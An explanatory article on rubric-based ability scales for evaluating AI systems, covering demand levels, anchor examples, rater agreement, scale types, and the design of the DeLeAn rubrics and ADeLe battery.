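# Rubric-based ability scales for evaluating AI: levels, anchor examples and rater agreement

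## What a graded ability scale is

A graded ability scale is an ordered set of levels describing how much of one ability a task demands. Each level has a short description and a few sample tasks. Raters, who may be people or language models, read a test question, compare it with the descriptions and samples, and give it a level. With enough rated questions, researchers can run an AI system on them and take the level at which it starts to fail as the system's ability.

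Grading turns yes-or-no questions into "how much" questions. For example, researchers have long disagreed about whether AI systems can reason. One explanation, reported in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), is that the two sides used tests that demand very different amounts of reasoning, so each was partly right.

### Performance and ability

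The usual way to evaluate an AI system is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions, and report the percentage it gets right. That percentage measures performance, which depends on the test as much as on the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. That score can't be used to predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. It is also a poor predictor of the model's scores on other mathematics tests.

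Ability is meant to be a property of the system alone. Zhou and colleagues define it as the demand level at which the system has a 50% chance of success, a long-standing approach in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. In their example, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, got 62% right on nearly 3,800 questions where the main demand was knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability came out at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5+. Its odds of success are therefore better than even at level 3 and worse than even at level 5.

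Suppose someone repeats the 699 level-5 questions in that set 500 times. Accuracy falls below 40% because almost all the questions are now hard. But the model's success rate on level-5 questions has not changed, so the curve relating success to level stays the same and the ability is still 4.3.

This example is simplified because it copies existing questions, which keeps their difficulty the same. People who want a harder benchmark usually write new questions. If the new level-5 questions were harder than the old ones in some way the raters missed, the success rate at level 5 and the ability estimate would both drop. This is a real possibility because the top level, "5+", has no upper limit. A change of test leaves the ability estimate unchanged only to the extent that raters have put equally demanding questions at the same level.

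### Comparing abilities with demands

Most tasks need several abilities at once, so each system gets a list of ability levels, called its ability profile, and each question gets a list of demand levels. In an invented example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has the ability profile (1,2,4,2) and a question has the demands (0,4,1,0).

| Dimension | System's ability | Question's demand | Margin |
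|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

According to the table, the system will probably fail because its ability on dimension 2 is two levels below what the question demands. Raising that ability to 4, or rewriting the question so that it demands only 2, would bring the odds of success on that dimension to about even. A reader could not predict or explain the likely failure from a score of 79.8%.

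This arithmetic assumes that a surplus in one ability cannot make up for a shortage in another, so the system's three spare levels on dimension 3 do not help it. Psychometricians call abilities "compensatory" when a surplus can help, and some real tasks probably allow this. For example, a system with weak spatial reasoning might still solve a geometry problem by turning it into algebra.

### The basic vocabulary

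A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, such as logical reasoning. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from behaviour and use it to explain and predict what a person or system does. An item is one question or problem in a test. A rubric defines a construct in writing and describes each of its levels. An anchor example is a sample task printed under a level to show raters what that level means.

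The *Nature* version of the work, published under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), includes a rubric for "attention and scan", the ability to find particular things in a stream of information. One anchor example at level 1 is finding the only blue car in a car park full of red ones. A level 3 example is finding everyone who wears glasses in a casual photo of 15 people at a barbecue, and a level 4 example is locating ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport. A level 5+ example is tracking two particular players through an entire basketball game as a spectator.

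An item has a separate level for each construct. In the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Inter-rater agreement is easy to confuse with inter-rater reliability. Agreement is how close different raters' levels for the same item are in absolute terms. Reliability is how well raters tell items apart, relative to their disagreement. If one rater gives three items levels 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the raters never agree, but their ratings correlate perfectly because they separate the items in the same way. Raters can also agree closely without showing that they can tell items apart. If nearly every item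 in a sample is a 3, two raters who mostly write "3" will agree closely, but their ratings give little sign that either can tell a harder item from an easier one.

The *Standards* that test designers follow, published jointly by the APA and two other American professional bodies, also define reliability more broadly, as the consistency of scores when a testing procedure is repeated. The usual coefficients are high when the error is small compared with the spread of the scores. Consistent scores can still be wrong. An examiner with a faulty answer key makes the same mistakes every time, which according to the *Standards* reduces validity but not reliability. Similarly, raters using a demand scale might all mistake long questions for difficult ones.

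Zhou and colleagues define validity in their glossary as the degree to which a test measures what its designers meant it to measure. Shepard (2016) sets out the more demanding definition from the *Standards*, which is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Under that definition, a scale can be called valid only for a particular interpretation and use. For example, there might be good support for using an ability score to predict which exam questions a chatbot will get wrong, but almost none for using it to justify letting the chatbot advise patients.

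### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Calling the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5+ makes them look like quantities, and whether they are depends on the kind of scale. The standard classification comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. His answer was that measurement comes in several kinds, and that the kind determines which calculations make sense. (The most basic kind, the nominal scale, uses numbers purely as labels, like those on football shirts.)

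An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the hardness scale for minerals, the classic example, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the steps between numbers may not be equal. Any renumbering that preserves the order works just as well.

An interval scale, such as Centigrade temperature or calendar dates, has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Converting between such scales, as from Centigrade to Fahrenheit, takes a formula of the form x′ = ax + b. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C.

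A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, like length, weight or a count of eggs. Converting from one unit to another, such as feet to inches, only requires multiplying by a constant (x′ = ax), so an object that is twice as long as another in feet is also twice as long in inches or any other unit.

Averages of ordinal levels depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose system A reaches level 1 on one scale and level 4 on another, while system B reaches level 3 on both. A averages 2.5 and B averages 3, so B looks better. If we renumber level 4 as 9 and level 5 as 10, the levels keep their order, so nothing of substance has changed on an ordinal scale. But A now averages 5 and B still averages 3, so A looks better. Stevens thought it would be pointless to ban averages of ordinal scores because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the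 steps between levels are unequal. He was stricter about reading off values between two ordinal levels, which he considered unacceptable. An ability of 4.3 is such a value, so anyone who reports one is assuming roughly equal steps.

Percentage scores are not obviously better. A later table by Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal. Some statisticians also reject the whole approach. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that people who choose statistics by Stevens's categories ignore old criticisms of them and decades of progress in data analysis. They object to using the categories as rules for statistical work. Someone who agrees with them can still ask whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

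### Three uses of rubrics

People use rubrics in three ways. They rate how much of an ability an item demands, which they can do before anyone has tried to answer it. They rate a whole system by matching what they know of its behaviour to a set of level descriptions. And they grade the quality of an answer, as a teacher grades an essay.

The same five-point numbering can be used to rate a problem, an AI system and a piece of work, which causes confusion. For a difficult proof, a rater might put the problem at level 5 for logical reasoning, an expert might place the AI system that attempted it at level 3, and a marker might give the system's muddled attempt 2 out of 5. These numbers do not conflict, because each one rates a different thing.

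A graded ability scale is used to rate items or whole systems. Grading answers is a separate practice, but it also depends on different judges reading the same descriptions in the same way, so it provides evidence about raters. The *Standards* treat differences between qualified raters' scores as a source of measurement error. Measuring ability also involves grading answers, because a person or program has to decide whether the system got each item right.

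### Where the practice comes from

Employers were early users of anchored scales. Hoffman (2012) traces research on the design of job-performance ratings from Paterson in 1922 to Smith and Kendall in 1963. Smith and Kendall proposed marking points on a scale with examples of behaviour at work. Sprecher (1965) was soon developing such scales for engineers in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*.

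Hoffman notes that, despite a huge literature on scale design, reviewers have found the results disappointing. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed…* compares a Smith-Kendall scale borrowed from another setting with a simpler numerical one. Raters using the borrowed scale had slightly better inter-rater reliability and more confidence in their ratings, but those using the simpler scale were less lenient and better at distinguishing between the people they rated. The suggested reasons for the borrowed scale's shortcomings are that the raters had not helped to develop it, or that some of its anchors did not suit the new setting. At least the first reason also applies to a language model using a rubric that other people wrote.

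The US Department of Labor applied the idea to jobs instead of workers. Its O\*NET database describes more than 900 occupations. Crawford, Reeder and colleagues (2021) explain in *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* that people who do a job rate what level of each kind of knowledge or activity it needs, on a seven-point scale with examples near the bottom, middle and top. This is close to rating the demands of a test item. For written comprehension, O\*NET's *Level Scale Anchors* puts highway signs at 2, an apartment lease at 4 and a manual on repairing artificial intelligence systems at 6. In an older O\*NET release, the manual was about missile guidance systems.

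Examiners needed something similar for exam papers, partly to check whether this year's paper was as demanding as last year's. Zhou and colleagues cite the CRAS scales, which Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp described in 2007. These have five levels and cover complexity, resources, abstractness, and the strategy needed for the task and for the response.

Language testers rate a person's overall ability. One level description in the US government's ILR scale, for example, is of somebody who understands short texts and exchanges but cannot keep up with long ones. An expert who assigns an AI system to a level makes much the same kind of judgment.

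PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, comes closest to the ability scores in AI evaluation. The OECD's *Proficiency Scale Construction* explains that PISA's scales are called "proficiency scales" rather than "performance scales" because they describe what people at a given level typically know and can do, not how they did in one sitting. The OECD also places question difficulty and student proficiency on a single scale, so readers can compare them directly.

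The difference is where the difficulty values come from. PISA's statisticians estimate them from students' answers, using a family of models called item response theory. Zhou and colleagues argue that this works for humans because samples of people are fairly stable over time, while the population of AI systems changes every few months, which changes the estimates. A rubric can avoid this problem because raters can set an item's level without anyone's answers, and researchers can then estimate a system's ability from its own results alone.

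### ADeLe and DeLeAn

The main example of this approach in AI is a pair of tools called DeLeAn and ADeLe. DeLeAn (for "demand-level annotation") is a set of 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5+ and three anchor examples per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make an item harder: how unusual it is and how long it takes. ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels") is a battery of 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated every item on every rubric, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Microsoft Research and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy started the work, according to the Leverhulme Centre's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*. They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published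 the paper on 1 April 2026. A 2021 rubric by Tolan and colleagues recorded only whether a task needed each ability, and DeLeAn added the levels.

### The steps in building a scale

Building such a scale takes roughly the seven steps below. Experts who rate whole systems skip the item ratings and match each system directly to the level descriptions. The order matters because mistakes in early steps carry into later ones. For example, raters can agree perfectly on a rubric that describes the wrong ability.

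1. Choose the abilities, and check that people can understand each one and tell it from the others.
2. Write a description of each level and put anchor examples under it.
3. Decide how far apart the levels are, or accept that only their order means anything.
4. Have several people rate the same sample of items independently, measure how closely they agree, and let them discuss the larger differences.
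5. Give the rubric to a language model and compare its ratings with the human ones before relying on it for thousands of items.
6. Run an AI system on the rated items, plot its success rate against demand level, and read off its ability.
7. Test whether the resulting scores support the use someone wants to make of them, such as predicting success on tasks the system has not yet tried.

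## Choosing which abilities to scale

Anyone who builds a set of ability scales first has to decide which abilities to include. *AI Extenders*, by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, notes that no standard catalogue of cognitive abilities exists. The choice matters because an ability profile covers only the abilities on the list. When a system fails for some other reason, its developers will either blame one of the listed abilities or treat the failure as noise.

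### Psychology, tasks or data

There are three obvious places to look for dimensions: human psychology, the tasks people give to AI systems, and test results.

Psychologists have named and measured abilities for more than a century. One popular scheme, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, has general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities such as quantitative reasoning and short-term memory below it, and many narrow abilities under each of those. A lot of human test data supports it, and people understand most of its terms. But it describes how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways.

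A list of tasks is closer to what users care about. Miller and Tang's taxonomy, which Zhou and colleagues use for comparison, sorts work for language models into six categories, including summarising, technical assistance and information retrieval. But you can infer little about a task's difficulty from its category, since summarising covers both a shopping list and a court judgment.

The data-driven option is to run many systems on many tests and look for groups of scores that rise and fall together. This needs no theory of the mind. However, the groups depend on which systems are in the sample. Of two such studies of language models, done a few months apart, one found three groups and the other found one. Someone still has to work out what each group means.

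DeLeAn takes its dimensions from lists that psychologists and AI researchers had already drawn up. It selected among these candidates by argument, then used statistics to check the selection.

### The original 14 abilities

The list behind DeLeAn began in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's work on which human abilities AI tools might extend, as pen and paper extend a mathematician's. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) then used the same list to link 59 kinds of work task to 328 AI benchmarks, to see which jobs AI research was most likely to affect.

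The entries came from several places: Thurstone's "primary mental abilities", the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the table of contents of a book on animal cognition, the main areas of AI research, and two lists of things a general-purpose AI ought to be able to do. Merging synonyms and related terms left 14 abilities:

- memory processes
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
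- attention and search
- planning, sequential decision-making and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and confidence assessment

Tolan and colleagues wanted abilities at a middle level of detail. They considered driving and musical skill too narrow, and general intelligence and creativity too broad, because these last two would influence every other ability on the list. Their main rule was to separate two abilities if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. Applied strictly, that rule would produce a very long list, so they had to balance it against keeping the list manageable.

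Six annotators then marked which abilities each work task absolutely required, and an ability counted if at least two of them marked it. Under this rule, calculating prices or budgets required only quantitative and logical reasoning. Resolving conflicts and negotiating required seven abilities, including quantitative and logical reasoning, which only two annotators had marked. Yes-or-no marks don't show whether one task requires more of this reasoning than the other, which is the kind of problem levels are meant to solve.

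DeLeAn does not include working memory or processing speed, which human intelligence tests commonly measure. Zhou and colleagues argue that these give little insight into AI, while reasoning and comprehension still mean something to people when applied to a machine. Tolan and colleagues do not consider processing speed a proper ability.

Leaving out speed seems right, because a person's speed is a fairly stable trait, but a language model can run faster on better chips without getting better at the task. The case for leaving out working memory is weaker. A language model has the whole question available at once, so it does not forget the beginning as a distracted person might, but long inputs can still make it less accurate. DeLeAn covers part of this problem with its scales for attention and task length.

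### From 14 abilities to 11, plus knowledge

Zhou and colleagues kept seven of the 14 abilities because their tests were text-only. This clearly rules out seeing, hearing and movement, but it is less clear why it rules out planning, or emotion and self-control, since text tasks can require these too. For example, an AI agent that organises a trip by email has to plan, but DeLeAn has no separate scale for planning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not fully cover navigation and leaves out robotics and systems that handle images or sound.

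They then discussed, over several rounds, whether to split any of the seven. They separated comprehension from expression because some tasks require understanding but no expression. They also separated logical from quantitative reasoning, and they divided metacognition into three dimensions because they found very different ideas under that name. The other four stayed whole, which makes 11 dimensions. The preprint calls these "primordial" abilities and the *Nature* version calls them "elemental".

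Zhou and colleagues added knowledge because the elemental abilities could not account for how well a system does in the sciences and humanities. This was a bigger departure, since Tolan and colleagues had deliberately left knowledge out, considering knowledge and experience unsuitable as properties of AI. That view is hard to maintain for language models, which can answer exam questions in medicine and law.

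Because the list of possible specialities is endless, the knowledge scales cover four broad areas plus everyday knowledge, which includes things like sports players and local traditions. Common sense, such as knowing that soup calls for a spoon, falls under the other dimensions. Medicine, law, business and agriculture share the "applied sciences" scale, so a system that knows a lot of medicine and very little law gets a single score that hides the difference.

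| Group | Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Elemental | Attention and scan | Finding or following particular things in a stream of information |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text, stories and other ways of conveying ideas |
| | Verbal expression | Producing and articulating ideas |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
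| | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps with the task and what doesn't |
| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Knowing what one knows, doesn't know or is unsure of |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about other agents' beliefs, desires and emotions |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises |
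| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Working out how objects are arranged and how they interact |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, education, business, engineering |
| | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life and media |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
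| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences |
| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature, philosophy, art |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests |
| | Volume | How long a competent person would need, on a logarithmic scale |
| | Unguessability | The chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, from 0 to 100 |

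### Three faults that distort difficulty

An item can be easy or hard for reasons that have little to do with the ability it is supposed to test. Each of the three extraneous dimensions is meant to detect one of these reasons.

The Atypicality scale is a check for contamination, which happens when a system has seen a test question, or one very like it, during training. The system may then answer correctly from memory and seem more able than it is. The check is indirect because raters judge how familiar an item looks and do not search the training data. A very odd question could still be in that data if someone posted the benchmark online.

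The Volume scale covers what Zhou and colleagues call amalgamation, the bundling of many easy steps into one item. Suppose an exercise has ten simple additions and is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. It demands no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition. But if a system gets each sum right 93% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). This is below the 50% success rate that defines ability, so a researcher who ignored the bundling would conclude that the system lacked the ability to do simple addition.

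Unguessability accounts for "funnelling", which means changing an item's difficulty through the number and quality of its answer options. A multiple-choice question with four options normally scores 75, because a random guess is wrong three times out of four, and a good open-ended question scores close to 100. Adding six wrong answers to the multiple-choice question makes it harder to guess without requiring more knowledge. Ability profiles leave unguessability out, and so have 18 entries, because it doesn't correspond to an ability a system could have. It still helps predict success.

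In ADeLe, atypicality and volume both correlate highly with the cognitive demands, perhaps because hard problems also tend to be unusual and long. Unguessability does not show the same pattern.

### Telling dimensions apart

Splitting an ability in two is only worthwhile if an item can be high on one part and low on the other. Zhou and colleagues call two dimensions redundant if nobody could construct such an item. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might be at level 4 for logical reasoning but require no thought about other minds, so logical reasoning and mind modelling are not redundant.

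This test is about items, whereas Tolan and colleagues' rule was about systems. Two abilities can therefore pass this test and still be redundant in a system's profile. For example, it is easy to write a question that demands a lot of comprehension and almost no expression, but if every language model were equally good at both, the two entries in its profile would always match.

Correlations provide a partial check. Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16,108 items on each dimension and compared the rankings. Most correlations are low or moderate. Two are above 0.8, and both involve the conceptualisation, learning and abstraction dimension, which is closely related to the metacognition dimensions and to logical reasoning. Everyday knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences and humanities correlate negatively with several dimensions, especially reasoning and other kinds of knowledge, as one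 would expect if history questions seldom involve algebra.

A low correlation is good evidence that two dimensions are distinct, because it implies that some items have very different levels on them. A high correlation is weaker evidence that they are redundant, because items that are high on one dimension and at 0 on the other may be rare in today's benchmarks but still possible to write. The two correlations above 0.8 therefore suggest that ADeLe has few items that could separate abstraction from the dimensions closest to it, but they do not prove redundancy.

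The ratings could also bias the correlations in either direction. Random rating errors would lower the correlations. But GPT-4o made all the ratings, and any tendency to give high levels to whatever looks difficult would raise the correlations, even though it rated each dimension in a separate query.

### How many dimensions are enough

Designers of human tests usually need only a few dimensions, partly because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Human tests are also short, and in a test with 50 questions, one odd question can distort the results, which limits how many abilities anyone can estimate. An AI system can answer all 16,108 items in ADeLe, so Zhou and colleagues argue that the data can support many more dimensions. But those items cannot cover every combination of levels, since six levels on each of 19 dimensions would require 6¹⁹ items, or about 600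 trillion.

One check is to remove some dimensions and see what gets worse. Zhou and colleagues did this with assessors, models that predict from an item's ratings whether a particular AI system will get it right. They trained an assessor for each of 15 language models and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

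| Dimensions used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 16, without the extraneous three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 11 broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Best six | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

(The 11 broad dimensions are not the 11 elemental abilities. They are the seven abilities before splitting, a single dimension for all knowledge, and the three extraneous dimensions. Where a broad dimension has several parts, the assessor uses the highest level among them.)

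Six dimensions keep most of the predictive power of the full set of 19. On entirely new benchmarks, the hardest case, 11 broad dimensions predict practically as well as all 19, and the best six do only 0.005 worse. Dropping the three extraneous dimensions worsens prediction by more than that, even though 16 remain. If prediction on new benchmarks were the only goal, the full set would be hard to justify.

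The better argument for keeping the full set of dimensions is that it helps explain a system's results. With one broad knowledge dimension, questions about contract law and chemistry could both be rated level 4, and the profile would not show which subject the system was weak in.

The best six dimensions also differ between model families. Zhou and colleagues ranked the dimensions by shuffling each one's levels among the items and measuring how much the predictions worsened. The top six were calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models have the same top six, in a different order. For the distilled DeepSeek models, which are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, natural science and spatial reasoning replace logical reasoning and identifying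 relevant information. Logical reasoning, which ranks second for Llama, is not even in the top ten for these models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a selection based on one set of models or benchmarks is likely to be a poor choice for others.

Shuffling also underrates some dimensions. If two are highly correlated, the assessor can recover much of the information lost from one by using the other. A dimension also can't contribute much if the battery barely tests it. Mind modelling ranked last of the 19, but most ADeLe benchmarks hardly require it. It would probably rank much higher on a battery of negotiation tasks.

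When dimensions were added in order of importance, the gains levelled off after about eight, particularly on new tasks and benchmarks. The paper suggests overfitting may be the cause, in which case more training data would make the later dimensions more useful.

### Human concepts and machine abilities

Zhou and colleagues accept the objection that any such list reflects the culture, and the species, of the people who wrote it. They describe all taxonomies as "culture-laden" and give "executive functions" as an example of a concept that may be more valid in some populations than in others. They rely on human concepts partly because they want people to be able to understand the dimensions. They also think AI systems are too arbitrary and changeable a population to be a good basis for a list of their own. Their taxonomy is not meant to be definitive, and they expect others to extend it.

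Culture probably matters most for everyday knowledge, which the rubric defines by what people in a given society typically know. A question about the rules of cricket is easier for people in Mumbai than for people in Minsk, so it is unclear which level a rater should give it.

For AI, the reliance on human concepts seems like the more serious problem. For example, language models have often miscounted the letters in a word, partly because they process text in chunks of several letters. People have no everyday name for the ability to work out which letters a chunk contains, because they never need it. A rater would presumably put a letter-counting question near the bottom of every scale, and the profile would then predict success. Good predictions overall show that the listed dimensions matter, but the list could still be incomplete. A cluster of failures on items rated low on every scale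 would suggest that a dimension is missing.

Tendencies are another gap. Tolan and colleagues left out personality traits because developers can simulate them in a machine by changing its goals. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that such "propensities" also affect success, and that having more of one is not always better. In one of their examples, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, and a system that is too cautious or too reckless will miss it.

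Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities, with levels from −3 to +3. One is the tendency to answer questions about things one doesn't know. This is close to DeLeAn's dimension for calibrating knowns and unknowns, but a system could recognise that it doesn't know something and answer anyway. The researchers found that propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. But they had written easy questions to bring out these tendencies, since other factors usually dominate on typical datasets, so the gain would probably be smaller on a battery like ADeLe.

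## Writing the levels and the anchor examples

After choosing the abilities, the builders of a scale have to describe what low, moderate and high levels of each one look like. The wording matters even more when a language model rates thousands of items, because the model has only the rubric's text and its existing associations with the words, while a human rater who is unsure what "moderate" means can ask a colleague.

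### The classic procedure

In 1970 Campbell, Dunnette, Lawler and Weick blamed the failure of most job-rating scales partly on their wording. In a passage quoted in Finley's *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (1975), they wrote that psychologists had paid too little attention to clear language, and that observers either did not understand the scales or thought them irrelevant.

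Smith and Kendall had already proposed a remedy in their 1963 paper *Retranslation of Expectations*. They wanted the anchors to come from people who knew the work, and they wanted to test each anchor before using it. Scales made this way are now usually called behaviourally anchored rating scales, or BARS. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People who know the job describe incidents in which someone did it well or badly.
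2. The researchers sort these incidents into dimensions, such as "explains things clearly to patients".
3. A second, similar group of people sorts the incidents again. The researchers drop any incident that too few people put back in its original dimension, using a cut-off percentage they set in advance.
4. Judges rate each remaining incident from very ineffective to very effective, on a scale of five to nine points. The researchers drop incidents whose ratings are widely spread, and use the average rating of each of the others as its position on the scale.

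The second sorting is the "retranslation". Translators similarly check a text by having someone else translate it back into the original language.

For example, suppose one incident is about a nurse who notices that a patient has stopped eating and phones the family. If nine of 20 judges in the sorting step put it under observation, eight under dealing with relatives and three elsewhere, it is a bad anchor for any of those dimensions. Suppose 18 of the 20 agree on the dimension of a second incident, but half of them rate it 2 out of 7 and half rate it 6. The average is 4, so it looks like a good anchor for the middle of the scale, even though nobody rated it there. Checking the spread of the ratings reveals this disagreement.

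Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) report in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* that using BARS in job interviews is associated with better predictions, more reliable ratings and less bias, but that the scales are slow and expensive to build. To save money, they collected incidents online from 68 people in response to 12 interview questions about social skills and found the answers good enough to make anchors from.

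Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Happy Hour*, describe more than 15 years of building BARS for the US military. They recommend interviewing four to six experts for a single task and 20 to 24 for something as broad as leadership. They advise against taking anchors from manuals, which at best describe competent performance and so don't help in writing anchors for the top and bottom of the scale.

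Phillips and colleagues also found that good anchors were not enough for raters to agree closely. Without a calibration session, in which raters practise on the same performances, agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. With a session, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Phillips and colleagues work for a company that develops these scales, which is a reason to discount their general enthusiasm, but there is less reason to doubt this finding because it does little to promote the product.

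### Inside a DeLeAn rubric

The anchors in DeLeAn are tasks, whereas Smith and Kendall's were things people had done at work. Zhou and colleagues published the full rubrics with the *Nature* paper. Each rubric starts with a general description of what the rater should judge. Six levels follow, each with a label from "none" to "very high", a short description and three anchors.

The rubric for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction is a good example. The table paraphrases each level and one of its anchors.

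| Level | What the task requires | One of the three anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recalling something or following an established procedure | Naming Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | Spotting a simple pattern | Continuing the series a, c, e, g |
| 2 | Generalising from a few examples, or using a simple analogy with something closely related | Working out what a "brolly" is from a sentence in which Alice opens one as it starts to rain |
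| 3 | Recognising broader patterns, or using analogies between moderately different areas | Reading a passage about "zorks" and learning that they are probably squirrels, and how the word behaves in a sentence |
| 4 | Combining several concepts, making complex analogies, testing complex hypotheses | Predicting which grids of coloured shapes are valid while the rule changes from colours to directions and then combines both |
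| 5+ | Inventing new ways to think about the problem | Solving a similar grid puzzle in which rules depend on how shapes compare, sometimes reverse, and apply again to the whole grid |

At level 0 the solver already knows the answer or how to get it. At level 1 the solver has to discover something, but it is in plain view. In the "brolly" anchor the solver also has to guess, by connecting the rain with what people usually open in it. In the "zork" passage the solver has to find a meaning and a grammar that fit all of the many clues. At level 4 the rule changes while the solver is working, though each new rule is built from familiar parts. At level 5+ the solver also has to realise that rules can refer to the pattern they belong to.

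These steps differ in kind. Level 3 has more clues than level 2, and the rule is no longer fixed at level 4. The order is convincing, but it is hard to say whether the steps are the same size, which is a separate problem in building a scale.

Level 0 includes complex procedures, as long as they are well established. Dividing one 20-digit number by another by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong, but it belongs at level 0 because the solver learns nothing new while doing it. A rater who used the scale as a general measure of difficulty would rate this item much too high.

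Several anchors come in pairs on the same subject. Unknown words appear at levels 2 and 3, and so do experiments on plant growth. Level 3 has a chess player learning Chinese chess, and level 4 has someone who knows both games learning Go. The rubric for attention and scan uses almost the same quiz question twice. The question asks who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing, and it moves from level 2 to level 3 when the list of possible authors grows from four names to eight and an introductory sentence is added.

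Pairs like this are useful because the rater can see what causes the difference in level, which here is the amount of text to search. The longer question is also harder to guess, but raters score that on the unguessability scale.

### Boundary rules

A rubric can warn raters against predictable mistakes. In the verbal expression rubric, Zhou and colleagues tell raters that multiple-choice questions are typically level 1, even if the options are long and complicated, because the system only has to pick one. Jargon does not raise the level either, since a sentence full of technical terms can still be simple. One level 1 anchor is a question about which chemicals react to make a given molecule. Answering it takes expertise in chemistry, but the answer is just a line of notation.

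Rules like these stop raters from counting the same difficulty twice. A law question with four paragraph-long options may be hard to understand and require a lot of legal knowledge, and its ratings for verbal comprehension and applied sciences should reflect that. If the rater also gave it a 4 for expression, a system that failed the question for lack of legal knowledge would seem to have trouble expressing itself.

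The verbal comprehension rubric has a similar rule about jargon. It also counts computer code and chemical notation as hard to understand only when the particular piece is convoluted. The attention and scan rubric covers finding something but not deciding what to look for, which belongs to the scale for identifying relevant information.

Another rule for verbal expression is that the level should reflect the simplest answer that would solve the task. This is sensible, but it makes the level depend on how strictly someone will mark the answer. "Explain why the First World War began" could take two plain sentences or a careful essay, so a rater who has not seen the marking scheme must base the level partly on a guess about how strict it is.

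A note about what counts as success can change the meaning of an item. In one anchor for calibrating knowns and unknowns, the solver has to add two large numbers and say whether the addition went well. According to the note, a solver who gets the sum wrong but says so has succeeded. Without the note, most raters would probably take the item for an arithmetic question.

### Adjectives in place of features

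The level descriptions for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction rely heavily on words like "basic", "moderate" and "substantial". These words convey little beyond the order of the levels, so the anchor examples mostly define what each level means. The descriptions for attention and scan are somewhat better because they mention distractors and the size of the area to search, although "several" and "numerous" are still vague.

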